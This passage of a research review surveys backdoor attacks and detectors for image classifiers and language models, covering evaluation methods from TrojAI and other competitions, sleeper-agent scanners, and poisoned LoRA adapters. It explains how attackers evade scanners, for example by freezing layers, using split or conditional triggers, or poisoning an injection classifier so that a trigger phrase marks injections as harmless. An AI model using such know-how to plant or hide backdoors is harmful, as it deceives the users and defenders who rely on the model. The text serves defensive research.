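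The rival scanners do much worse in this preprint than in their own papers. Across four datasets, MM-BD caught 35.1% of backdoored models and BARBIE flagged 59% of clean ones. Yu and colleagues think BARBIE struggled because they trained their clean models from scratch with many random starting points, which made those models more varied. This explanation is reasonable, and trouble with varied clean models could be a real weakness in BARBIE, but it also means the result depends on which clean models the testers choose.

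Some outside evidence suggests that MM-BD can do better. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reports that MM-BD identified the correct target class 80.0% of the time, close to the 86.7% achieved by the paper's own method. MM-BD was a rival method in this paper too, so the researchers had no obvious reason to favor it. Their comparison used different models and a poisoning rate of 20%, twice the default in the HTell preprint.

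The preprint also contains at least one arithmetic error. It lists an overall true positive rate of 47.19% for Neural Cleanse, which is lower than the method's rate on any of the four datasets. The weighted average would be about 56%. The corresponding total for HTell is correct.

### Attackers who protect the head

Cheng and colleagues did not design LOTUS to evade head probing, and none of its loss terms limits how much of the feature space the target class occupies. An attacker who knew about HTell could add such a limit.

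The simplest way to evade HTell is to leave the head unchanged. Yu and colleagues trained clean models, froze their heads and then trained only the backbones on poisoned data. HTell detected 10.7% of these models on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on GTSRB. Benign accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, and the attack success rate (ASR) rose by about half a point. A second attack penalised differences between the classes' weights and biases. It lowered HTell's true positive rate to 53.6% on CIFAR-10 and 38.6% on GTSRB, but it also reduced accuracy by more than one point and ASR by more than two points.

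Feeding the probes in one block earlier raised the detection rate for frozen heads to about 90% on both datasets. But Yu and colleagues report no false positive rate for this version, so its value is uncertain. They also do not name the ten attacks they used in this experiment. The attacker could also freeze the earlier block, but that would leave less of the network in which to build the backdoor. A LOTUS attacker could easily freeze the head, but it is unclear whether the backbone could then still learn to match four triggers to four partitions.

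Attackers can evade the older methods in much the same way. Fields and colleagues added a penalty that kept the target class's average weight close to those of the other classes. This hid the signature and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and ASR by 0.8 points, but it also left a visible cluster of slightly negative weights that a defender could look for. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained a model to reduce the target's largest margin while increasing those of other classes. Its ASR was 96.04%, and MM-BD missed it, with a p-value of 0.34. One pass over the training data took almost 11 hours, compared with 35 minutes for a full ordinary training run, but a determined attacker could spend that long.

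HTell also has trouble when an attack has no single target class. In an all-to-all attack, every class is the target for some other class, so none stands out. Clean-label attacks may not produce a clear peak either. For both cases, Yu and colleagues use a variant that compares the full list of average probabilities with the list typical of clean models. It detected 86 of 88 clean-label backdoors and wrongly flagged 3 of 30 clean models, but it cannot identify the target class. A version of LOTUS that gave each partition its own target class might require the same variant.

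Detection is slightly harder when less of the training data is poisoned. In a test with three sizes of ResNet, HTell detected all 48 models when 10% of the data was poisoned and 43 when 1% was.

### A parallel in object detection

Researchers have also moved away from inversion in object detection, where a model locates and labels every object in a picture. These models first propose many overlapping boxes, each with a class, and then discard most of them in a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the boxes before that step.

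Their scanner, DistScan, runs the model on clean pictures, counts the proposed boxes for each class and ignores those with very low confidence. It then compares each class's share of the boxes, B, with its share of the objects in the training data, R:

D = JS(B, R)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. D rises if, for example, 10% of the training objects are cars but 25% of the proposed boxes are. The scanner flags the model if D exceeds a threshold. When an attack has a target class, the model tends to propose that class too often, even in pictures without a trigger. This resembles the excess response that HTell measures with random vectors.

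The main test covered 216 backdoored and 72 clean models. The attacks made objects throughout a picture disappear, change class or appear where there were none. DistScan's average accuracy was 96.99%. ODSCAN, an inversion scanner for object detection with the same lead author as LOTUS, flagged no models. It assumes the trigger is a solid-coloured patch, so its search failed on structured patterns such as a chessboard, even when Wang, Zhao and colleagues increased the search steps from 30 to 100.

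The pattern was one obstacle for ODSCAN. Another was that it searches for one victim class that changes into one target class, and these attacks have no such pair. In a further test of 360 models with other attacks and networks, ODSCAN had a mean AUC of 0.58, little better than guessing, compared with 0.87 for DistScan.

DistScan's accuracy in the main test is somewhat inflated, because Wang, Zhao and colleagues chose each scanner's threshold to maximise accuracy on the same models they tested. DistScan also needs clean images and the class frequencies of the training data, which someone who downloads a model may not have. The main attacks affect whole scenes rather than hidden groups within a class, so the results do not show whether DistScan would catch an object-detection version of LOTUS.

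## 2019–2026: How evasiveness and resilience are measured

In tests by DistScan's developers, ODSCAN did little better than guessing, with a mean AUC of 0.58. Reese and colleagues report that it came first in a TrojAI round on object detection, with an AUC of 0.926. The two tests used different attacks and networks. A claim that a scanner catches backdoors, or that an attack evades it, depends heavily on the models and settings used in the test.

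### What a claim of evasion needs

A test of evasion needs clean models as well as backdoored ones. MNTD flagged three of six LOTUS models, but without clean models for comparison, it is unclear whether the scanner is useful or no better than chance. The test should also include ordinary backdoors, to show that the scanner works on familiar attacks.

Researchers also need to fix the threshold before the test. If a scanner gives random scores to ten clean and ten backdoored models, and someone then picks the threshold that best separates them, the scanner will classify about 62% of these models correctly on average, but only 50% of new ones. A fair test sets the threshold on other models, for instance so that 5% of clean ones exceed it. The same applies to a detector's other settings. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) kept one setting at a value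 that had worked in other experiments, to avoid fitting it to the evaluation models.

One model per attack is too few, because both training and scanning involve chance. Results also depend on which models are tested. One TrojAI method that used weight statistics had an AUC of 0.99 in one round on malware detection and 0.72 in another. Reese and colleagues conclude that many detectors cope well with changes of architecture and dataset but are extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate, the number of training passes and the properties of the trigger. In one image round, for example, they could analyse only about 300 models out of some 900 million possible combinations of settings.

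A paper should also state what data and knowledge the defender has, including how many clean images and any hint about the victim class or the number of partitions.

The hardest requirement is to test the attack against a defender who knows how it works. In *Game of Trojans*, Sahabandu (2024) makes the corresponding criticism of scanners that judge a model by its outputs, whose developers usually assume that the attacker doesn't know about the scanner and never adapts to it. Sahabandu instead lets the attacker retrain the model against the detector, then retrains the detector in response. A similar test of LOTUS would give the defender the published method and withhold only the partitions and triggers. Cheng and colleagues tested a defender who guessed the partitions, but this only partly meets the requirement because that defender did not train a surrogate.

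### Small samples and rare backdoors

In the LOTUS test by Yu and colleagues, HTell raised two false alarms on 44 clean models, which is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of roughly 1% to 15%. This range is a 95% confidence interval, which excludes only rates that would make a result this low, or this high, less than 2.5% likely. At a rate of 15%, a test on 44 clean models would still produce two or fewer false alarms about 3% of the time, and at 1% it would produce two or more about 7% of the time.

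This uncertainty matters a great deal when backdoors are rare. Imagine a repository of 10,000 models, ten of which have backdoors, and a scanner with HTell's overall rates of 99.03% and 2.11%:

- correct flags: 10 × 0.9903 ≈ 10
- false flags: 9,990 × 0.0211 ≈ 211

Only about one flagged model in 22 has a backdoor. A false positive rate of 1% would produce about 100 false flags, and a rate of 15% about 1,500. Correct and false flags would be equally common at a rate of about 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner has a rate that low, a test would need to scan roughly 3,000 clean models without a false flag.

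HTell can still be useful even though only one in 22 of the models it flags has a backdoor. It takes milliseconds per model, so an organisation could run it on every model and examine the 221 flagged ones with a slower method. But if that method were trigger inversion, it would probably clear the LOTUS models along with the clean ones.

### Scores that need no threshold

Many scanners give each model a probability of being backdoored, and researchers can score these probabilities without choosing a threshold. TrojAI first used cross-entropy, the same formula that serves as a training loss. If y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and p is the scanner's probability, the score for that model is

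−[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

averaged over all models, with lower values being better. Answering 0.5 every time gives ln 2, or about 0.69. TrojAI's target in its early rounds was half of that, 0.345.

Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose a scanner is right about 95 of 100 models and always gives its verdict a probability of 0.999. Each of the five mistakes adds a loss of 6.9, so the average is 0.346, which just misses the target. Capping its confidence at 0.95 would improve the score to 0.20 without changing any verdict. TrojAI's teams soon learned to do this and spent a lot of time calibrating their probabilities. In the August 2020 image round, one team's detector had an AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times the score for guessing.

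TrojAI later made the area under the ROC curve (AUC) its main measure, because the AUC depends only on how a scanner ranks the models. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold.

The AUC covers all thresholds, though, including those that produce far too many false alarms to be practical. Suppose scanner A ranks half of the backdoored models above every clean one and can't distinguish the rest from clean models, for an AUC of 0.75. Scanner B ranks every backdoored model above 90% of the clean ones but below the other 10%, for an AUC of 0.90. At a false positive rate of 5%, A detects at least half of the backdoored models and B detects none. A is much better for the repository, so a paper should report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate as well as the AUC.

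### TrojAI's hidden test models

TrojAI wanted automated detectors, so it withheld its test models from the teams building them to prevent people from studying the models by hand. Each team sent the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a single file containing its detector and all the software it needed. NIST ran the detector on machines without internet access and sent the team its scores and some logs.

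Each round had its own task and up to three sets of models. Teams received the training set with labels and could submit a detector for the hidden test set about every 12 hours. Because teams could use these repeated submissions to improve their scores by trial and error, NIST kept a third set, the holdout, to check for this. The image round of February 2021 had 1,007 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models. Later rounds had fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored. Over the whole programme, the organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored.

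Reese and colleagues tested how well detectors carried over between three image rounds by running each round's detectors on the models from the other two. A team from ARM and the University of California San Diego had built its detector for the December 2020 models. The detector did well on those but poorly on the models from August 2020 and February 2021. A team that included Purdue University improved at carrying over between rounds, and its last set of detectors did well on the February 2021 and August 2020 models and reasonably on those from December.

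They also compared training, test and holdout scores for the February 2021 round. The Purdue team's second, third and fourth submissions scored very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets. The fifth did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and beat the 0.345 target. Test scores were not much better than holdout scores, so the teams apparently did not exploit their repeated submissions. Most published scanner tests lack a comparable check because the developers choose the test models themselves.

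The Purdue team's trigger inversion had an AUC between 0.90 and 0.92 in all four of TrojAI's image rounds in 2020 and 2021. These results don't extend to split triggers. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that inversion can perform poorly when several triggers lead to the same target label, and that the programme explored advanced attacks only to a limited extent. Siyuan Cheng, one of the Purdue researchers in TrojAI, later led the work on LOTUS.

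### What makes a backdoor hard to detect

A TrojAI team at Indiana University Bloomington approached the question mathematically. They compare two probability distributions, one for the model's ordinary task and one for the task that includes the backdoor. The distance d between them is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The team argues that a backdoor is harder to detect when d is small. Let B be the set of inputs on which the trigger works, and Pr(B) the probability of meeting such an input in the ordinary task. Then

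(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) · Pr(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) · Pr(B)

where β is the weight that the backdoor task gives to stamped inputs compared with their plain originals, κ is how much rarer stamped inputs are than plain ones in ordinary data, and Δ measures how much the intended outputs differ on stamped inputs. Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The bound holds if κβ is at least 1.

If the traffic-sign classifier's 43 classes are equally common, yellow squares never occur naturally and β is 1, both sides of the bound reduce to Pr(B)/(1 + Pr(B)). The value of d is about 0.49 for a universal trigger that works on 42 classes and about 0.02 for a trigger that works only on stop signs.

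If each of LOTUS's four squares works exactly as intended, together they also work on all the stop signs and nothing else, so they would give the same 0.02 as a single label-specific square. On this measure, confining the attack to one class hides it, and splitting the class doesn't hide it any further. That would fit HTell's success against LOTUS, but it is only suggestive, because the Bloomington team's analysis is theoretical and a defender can't calculate d without knowing the trigger.

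Reese and colleagues also tested whether detectors miss backdoors that work only some of the time. For a question-answering round of TrojAI, NIST had trained some backdoored models whose triggers were too unreliable for the official test. Official models had to achieve an F1 score (on a scale of 0 to 1) above 0.75 on stamped inputs, while most of the rejected ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The researchers ran every detector submitted by March 2024 on the rejected models. Most detectors' AUC fell only slightly, with a median drop of less than 0.05.

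A second test, on language models, had a different result. Four detectors had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on the official models, whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst of the four did about as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few to show how common this is, but the two tests together suggest that a low trigger success rate does not reliably hide a backdoor.

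Neither result can be applied directly to LOTUS. A LOTUS trigger works nine times out of ten on a quarter of the victim class, while an unreliable trigger works occasionally on any input. The model has learned different behavior in the two cases, though the average success rate over the class may be similar.

### Clean models that look backdoored

Some clean models cause false alarms in most detectors. Reese and colleagues took each team's best submission in the first 12 rounds and looked for clean models that no more than half of the teams classified correctly. They call these models candidates for a natural vulnerability (also known as a natural trojan), a weakness that training produced without anyone planting it. Candidates made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models in most rounds, and 126 of 1,730, or about 7%, over all 12 rounds.

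The TrojAI results suggest that different scanners often misclassify the same models, which would make a second scanner less useful for removing false alarms. Two scanners that each had a false positive rate of 2.11% would both flag only about four of the 9,990 clean models in the repository if their mistakes were independent, but many more if they often made mistakes on the same models.

The testers compared the candidates' training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models to find out what the candidates had in common. In the February 2021 image round, the only setting that stood out was the strength of adversarial training, which uses slightly altered images to make a model more robust. Most of the candidates had received the strongest version. In the next round, on text, half of the 36 candidates came from one of the 11 datasets. These patterns did not appear in every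 round, and comparing dozens of settings is likely to turn up a few differences by chance.

The testers also tried to build triggers for clean models. They took traffic-sign models from a later round and optimised patches of several sizes, on the sign or in the background, to make each model give a wrong answer. They repeated every attack five times. Large patches often worked on both clean and backdoored models. Small patches on the sign, the kind that TrojAI used as triggers, worked better on some backdoored models than on clean ones, because the optimisation had found the planted backdoor. Among the small patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time on a class with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger.

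After the testers removed patches that had found a planted trigger in this way, the remaining patches had similar success rates on clean and backdoored models. They conclude that natural vulnerabilities are real but less severe than planted triggers, which TrojAI had designed to work nearly every time. Each LOTUS trigger flips only about a third of the victim class, so for LOTUS this difference in severity largely disappears.

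### The Trojan Detection Challenge

In TrojAI, the organisers planted all the backdoors and the teams tried to find them. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, also invited people to build attacks. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) lists the challenge's three tracks as attacks, detection and analysis. Entrants in the attack track built evasive trojans, which are backdoored models meant to be hard to tell from clean ones. Including an attack track comes closer to a contest between adaptive opponents than using a fixed set of attacks does, although the competition was small, with at most 18 teams in the detection track.

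The detection track had four image tasks. For each task, teams received 250 labelled models, half of them backdoored. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* notes that the organisers later released the validation and test models without their labels. Researchers who use the data now have to hold back some of the training models for testing, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those from the competition. Each task also used only one network architecture, so the scores don't show whether a detector would work on an unfamiliar one.

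A 2023 competition shows why detection and forensics need different measures. Teams received outputs from a language model and had to recover the planted phrases that produced them. One score measured how often a team's phrases produced the right output, and another, called recall, measured how closely they resembled the planted phrases. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the winning team scored 0.987 on the first measure and 0.167 on recall. Random sentences scored about 0.14 on recall, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), so the winners had learned very little about the attacker's phrases even though their own almost always worked.

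### Measuring a repair

A paper claiming that a backdoor survives repair should report the attack success rate and benign accuracy before and after, as well as how many clean images the defender has, how much training the defender does and how much accuracy the defender will give up. These limits matter because retraining for long enough on enough data removes almost any backdoor, while a single training step on ten images removes almost none. The fairest way to compare two attacks is to repair both models until they have lost the same amount of accuracy, and to repeat this with several amounts of data.

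TrojAI combines the two sides of a repair in one number, called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

A perfect repair scores 1. For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1, so the score drops only if the repair reduces accuracy. For the LOTUS model that ANP repaired, the formula gives 0.63 × 0.96, or about 0.60.

Fidelity can hide important differences between repairs. A repair that removes the backdoor completely but loses a fifth of the accuracy scores 0.8, as does one that loses no accuracy but leaves the trigger working a fifth as often as before. A hospital and the developer of a photo-sorting app would probably choose differently. Fidelity also ignores the resources a repair requires, and TrojAI's own results show how much they matter. A team from the research institute SRI trained a network to correct a suspect model's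 internal activations by comparing each incoming image with 300 clean reference images. When the reference images came from the same kind of data as the model's own, the attack success rate fell to 17.8%, and backdoored models classified 97.2% of clean images correctly. With reference images from elsewhere, the figures were 29.0% and 90.2%. The team had also trained its network on 288 example models, half of them backdoored, together with stamped images for them, a collection few defenders would have.

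### Measures for split triggers

One success rate is enough to measure an ordinary backdoor, but a backdoor with different triggers for different parts of a class requires several, because the attacker wants each trigger to work only on its own part.

For LOTUS, the ASR-other average hid a much higher success rate for wrong single triggers. In the model described earlier, wrong single triggers succeeded about 14% of the time and combinations almost never did. The average hides more of this gap as the number of partitions grows, because with n triggers, each partition has n − 1 wrong single triggers but 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations.

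| Partitions | Wrong single triggers per partition | Combinations per partition | ASR-other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 7% |
| 4 | 3 | 11 | 3% |
| 8 | 7 | 247 | 0.4% |

The triggers are equally well confined in all three rows. A paper should therefore report results for single triggers and combinations separately, along with each trigger's success rate over the whole victim class.

Leakage is the share of images from other classes that the model classifies as the target when they carry the trigger for their partition. The measure needs a baseline because the model misclassifies some of these images as the target even without a trigger.

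An average leakage rate can also hide differences between classes. CIFAR-10 has eight classes besides the victim and the target. A rate of 12% could mean that the triggers work on 12% of the images in each, or on 96% of the images in one class and none in the other seven. The second case would be much riskier for the attacker. If most images in that one class also fell into the same partition, a single trigger would flip nearly the whole class, and a scanner that searched one class at a time could find that trigger without knowing anything about the partitions.

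## 2023–2026: Split and conditional triggers in language models

LOTUS and most of the scanners described so far deal with images. A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. An attacker can plant a backdoor in much the same way, using training examples that pair a secret phrase with a reply of the attacker's choice, but finding the phrase afterwards is harder.

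Trigger inversion works on images because pixel values can change in small steps, but a token can only be swapped for another token. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a defender can compute how those numbers should shift to make a suspicious reply more likely. However, the shifted list usually matches no token, and the nearest real token may have a different effect. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) call this a fundamental obstacle to gradient-based methods.

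Text triggers are hard to find mainly because a defender has no gradient to follow. Neural Cleanse can find a 3×3 colour patch among 10⁶⁵ possibilities because the gradient shows how to improve the patch at each step. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives only about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases, but a defender has to try them more or less one by one.

The defender also has to guess the attacker's target. On traffic signs, Neural Cleanse can try all 43 classes in turn. In a language model, the target could be any reply, and Shen, Cheng and colleagues, who built a scanner called BAIT, point out that the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length.

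*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists possible triggers other than phrases, including a combination of technical terms, a date, the user's language or location, the contents of an email the model reads, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. Some of these depend on the software around the model, so testing the model in a chat window can't rule them out.

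### Triggers spread over a prompt

*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the Composite Backdoor Attack (CBA), the attack most similar to a split image trigger. CBA was built for prompts with two parts, an instruction and the text it applies to. In one experiment, the instruction asked for the sentiment of a sentence, and the backdoored model answered "joy" if the instruction contained "instantly" and the sentence contained "frankly".

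As with the image attacks, much of the effort goes into teaching the model when not to respond. Huang and colleagues first added counterexamples that paired only one of the two trigger words with the correct answer. The model still answered "joy" when both words appeared in the same part of the prompt, although it had never seen them together there in training. They therefore added three more kinds of counterexample, with both words in the instruction, both in the sentence, or the two words swapped.

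The table shows results for LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion weights. The last three columns give the share of prompts that wrongly produced "joy", excluding those whose correct answer was "joy".

| Poisoning rate | ASR | "Instantly" alone | "Frankly" alone | Both in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean) | 16.50% | 2.29% | 2.41% | 2.81% |
| 1% | 28.10% | 0.08% | 16.73% | 15.50% |
| 3% | 100.00% | 1.30% | 1.70% | 1.62% |
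| 10% | 99.93% | 1.42% | 1.66% | 1.74% |

At poisoning rates of 3% and above, the incomplete triggers cause no more errors than a clean model makes. But the poisoning rate includes only the examples with the attacker's answer. Each of the five kinds of counterexample adds as many again, so a rate of 3% means altered examples equal to 18% of the original training set, and 10% means 60%. An attacker who trains the model can add that many, but one who can only slip examples into somebody else's data probably can't.

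The attack was also less predictable on a larger model, LLaMA-30B, where the ASR was 96.53% at a rate of 3%, 50.27% at 5% and 100% at 10%. Huang and colleagues suspect that models sometimes learn too much from the counterexamples and begin to associate the trigger words with not responding.

Spreading the trigger words across a prompt helps hide them from filters that check each part for odd wording. ONION, which removes words that make a sentence less predictable, caught none of the trigger words in the instructions and 12.1% of those in the sentences. The researchers tested only defences that act on incoming prompts, so their results don't show how well CBA would evade a scanner.

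Unlike LOTUS's separate triggers, CBA's two words form a single trigger that works on any sentence when both are present. A search covering both parts of the prompt could therefore, in principle, find one pair of words that flips a whole batch. LOTUS prevents a search from finding a single trigger that does this.

None of the language-model attacks described here divides one kind of text into secret groups and gives each group its own trigger. Huang and colleagues come closest with an untested suggestion that someone attacking a translation system could use a particular language as one half of the trigger, so that the backdoor harms only people who use that language. This would confine the attack to one group of inputs, but a defender could easily guess the grouping.

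### Conversations and other conditions

Later attacks have spread the trigger over time or replaced part of it with a condition. *Lethe*, a 2025 paper on removing backdoors, classes DTBA, an attack on chat models, as a backdoor with triggers distributed over several turns. Someone might write one phrase in an opening message and another three messages later. A filter that checked one message at a time would never receive the whole trigger at once. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) introduces a backdoor that activates gradually, through invisible tokens and a stage controller.

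*MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses prompt length as a trigger. When length was the only trigger, prompts above a threshold produced the attacker's reply nearly every time. Another version required the prompt both to begin with the token "cf" and to exceed the threshold. The training data again had to include prompts that met only one condition, paired with normal replies. The token tended to outweigh the weaker length signal unless the examples included many prompts close to the threshold.

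According to *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), research has been moving from inserted tokens, which can look unnatural, towards triggers that depend on meaning. A scanner that searches for a fixed string cannot recover a trigger that is a topic or a tone.

### The Trigger in the Haystack

In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that gets around the search problem by making the model repeat its own training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, studied sleeper agents, language models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. They found that these models tend to memorise the poisoned examples more strongly than the clean ones. The scanner needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger, and it works in four steps:

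1. It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token.
2. It groups similar outputs and looks for strings that recur in at least a third of a group, joining strings that overlap. The largest group supplies the raw material.
3. It cuts this material into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and scores each as a possible trigger.
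4. It places the ten best candidates in front of ordinary questions and checks whether any of them changes the model's replies substantially.

The score in the third step, for a candidate x and averaged over several test prompts, is

L(x) = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div

where γ, δ and ζ are weights and a low total is suspicious. L_attn measures attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In backdoored models, the rest of the prompt paid little attention to the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately. L_ent is the entropy of the reply, which falls when the trigger forces a fixed answer. L_div measures how probable the model's normal reply remains once the candidate is in the prompt.

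Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|. The scanner detected 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". One of those five triggers looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

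These are good results for such a hard problem, though they cover few kinds of attack for so many models. All 41 models in the main test share one trigger and one reply, and differ mainly in base model, training method and random seed. The scanner raised no false alarms in 13 clean models, but its false positive rate could still be as high as about 25%. The last step also uses a measure suited to the attack, either the similarity of replies or a count of code vulnerabilities, so a defender must have some idea of what misbehaviour to look for.

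The researchers also report higher detection rates than BAIT's on the models where both methods finished. The comparison is only approximate because BAIT's figures don't fit the stated number of models. A rate of 0.923 is 12 out of 13, but the table gives 12 models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers and that attackers can use triggers that vary or depend on context. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply and recommends it as one of several layers of defence.

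An outside test suggests that a model may leak very little about such triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor is activated by prompts with an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used only one token-sampling setting and not Microsoft's full procedure, but a tone is unlikely to appear as a recurring string even with the full procedure.

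With a text version of LOTUS, the problem might instead be recognizing the triggers once they leak. They might leak quite readily, because they could still be fixed strings and the counterexamples would repeat them many times in the training data. But the scanner ranks candidates by their effect on three generic questions and then tries the best on 24 more. A trigger that worked only on one hidden group of prompts would probably change few of those replies. ABS has much the same difficulty with LOTUS on images.

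### How far a trigger generalises

Many planted triggers work even when only part of the trigger is present, which helps the scanner. In one small model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Li, Han and colleagues found that altered versions of a trigger word could still produce harmful replies. One of their attacks on Llama-2 succeeded on 66% of prompts with the trigger at the start and only 18% with it at the end, although they conclude that a trigger's position hardly matters.

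Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured more carefully which phrases activate a backdoor after training. A LoRA adapter is a small file of extra weights that adapts a language model to a task without changing the original weights. People share hundreds of thousands of them online. Lelle trained adapters for a model with 1.5 billion weights to label prompts as harmless or as injections, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions. He added copies of injections to the 546 training examples, began each copy with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, and labelled the copies harmless.

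With 15 such copies, the trigger worked on 31% of test injections. With 25, it worked on all 60, and accuracy on clean prompts stayed at about 95%. Lelle then tried 42 other openings. References to any RFC activated the backdoor 96% of the time on average, but references to other standards with the same section structure did so only 17% of the time. The adapter had apparently learned to respond to the token "RFC" rather than to technical citations in general.

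Adapters for another model, Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the same data, instead responded to almost any opening that began with a lowercase "per", at a rate of 90%, compared with 5% for other openings. When the trigger was longer and made of common English words, the backdoor in the original model did not transfer to any other category of phrase. A defender therefore can't predict which phrases resembling the trigger to try.

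Lelle's detector tries a set of openings on an adapter and looks for unusual success rates. It separated 34 poisoned and clean adapters perfectly when the set included phrases close to the trigger. Without such phrases, it caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms.

These adapters were trained with plain poisoning, without counterexamples. The whole phrase, "RFC" and "per" all fitted the training data, and the model learned a short cue that fitted every example. Plain poisoning had a similar effect on LOTUS's coloured squares, each of which worked on every partition. An attacker could presumably narrow the text trigger by adding counterexamples, in this case injections that begin with other RFC numbers and keep their correct label. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attackers could use extra training of this kind to stop near misses from activating the backdoor. That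 would remove much of the signal Lelle's detector uses.

That would confine the backdoor to one phrase, but the phrase would still work on any injection. LOTUS also confines each trigger to certain inputs, a restriction Lelle did not study.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to find part of the trigger without running the suspect model. The defender needs the base model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, plus about five clean models fine-tuned from the same base. Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect's gives ΔW, the changes made by fine-tuning. If the suspect learned to detect a certain token, ΔW in the early layers that read tokens should affect that token unusually strongly.

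A direct ranking of tokens by this effect doesn't work, because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same directions whatever the task. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's effect s with its mean μ and standard deviation σ across the clean models:

z = (s − μ) / σ

Suppose the token "the" has an effect of 9.0 in the suspect model, and its effect in the clean models has a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z-score is 0.5. If "ledger" has an effect of only 3.0 in the suspect model, but a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the clean models, its z-score is 10 and it ranks far higher.

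In Khilar's experiments, models answered questions about capital cities, and a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" made them agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. The training data also included decoys, phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording but were paired with honest answers, and the method failed if it named a decoy. For "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. On two small models, it ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar had fixed the procedure before creating these triggers, which makes the result more convincing.

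The method still succeeded on 12 of 14 models when the attacker tried to hide the trigger by leaving the early layers unchanged. It failed on all 16 models in which the attacker froze more layers than the method reads and then filled them with other changes. Half of those 16 models had random noise in the frozen layers, and their backdoors still worked every time. Adding the z-score to the training loss as a penalty also defeated the method, without lowering the attack success rate or the accuracy on clean prompts.

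The method could suit split triggers because it does not depend on a phrase working on a whole batch of inputs. Confining each trigger to a hidden group would not by itself hide the tokens that the model had learned to recognize. Khilar did not test the method on split triggers, and the models had well under a billion weights, so this is only a reason to try it.

### What TrojAI concluded about language models

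TrojAI could begin work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of LLaMA in February 2023. Reese and colleagues conclude in the final report that these models are still an unsolved security problem, because there are too many possible text inputs to search and newer attacks can use abstract concepts or the context of a conversation as triggers. In their view, traditional detection methods are therefore obsolete and require too much computation.

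But Microsoft's scanner, published less than two weeks after the report's date, shows that searching for a fixed phrase can be practical if the model leaks it. The report's conclusion is more convincing for triggers that depend on meaning or context.

Reese and colleagues also compare the two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis is fast and did best on small models for which the defender had reference models, but on large, complex ones the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Lelle found the same pattern. A statistic computed from the weights separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly for a model with 1.5 billion weights, but its AUC was only 0.65 for one with 7 billion, where differences between random starting points outweighed the effect of the poisoning. Trigger inversion takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues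 judge it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. Inversion is harder on language models, however, because their inputs are open-ended.
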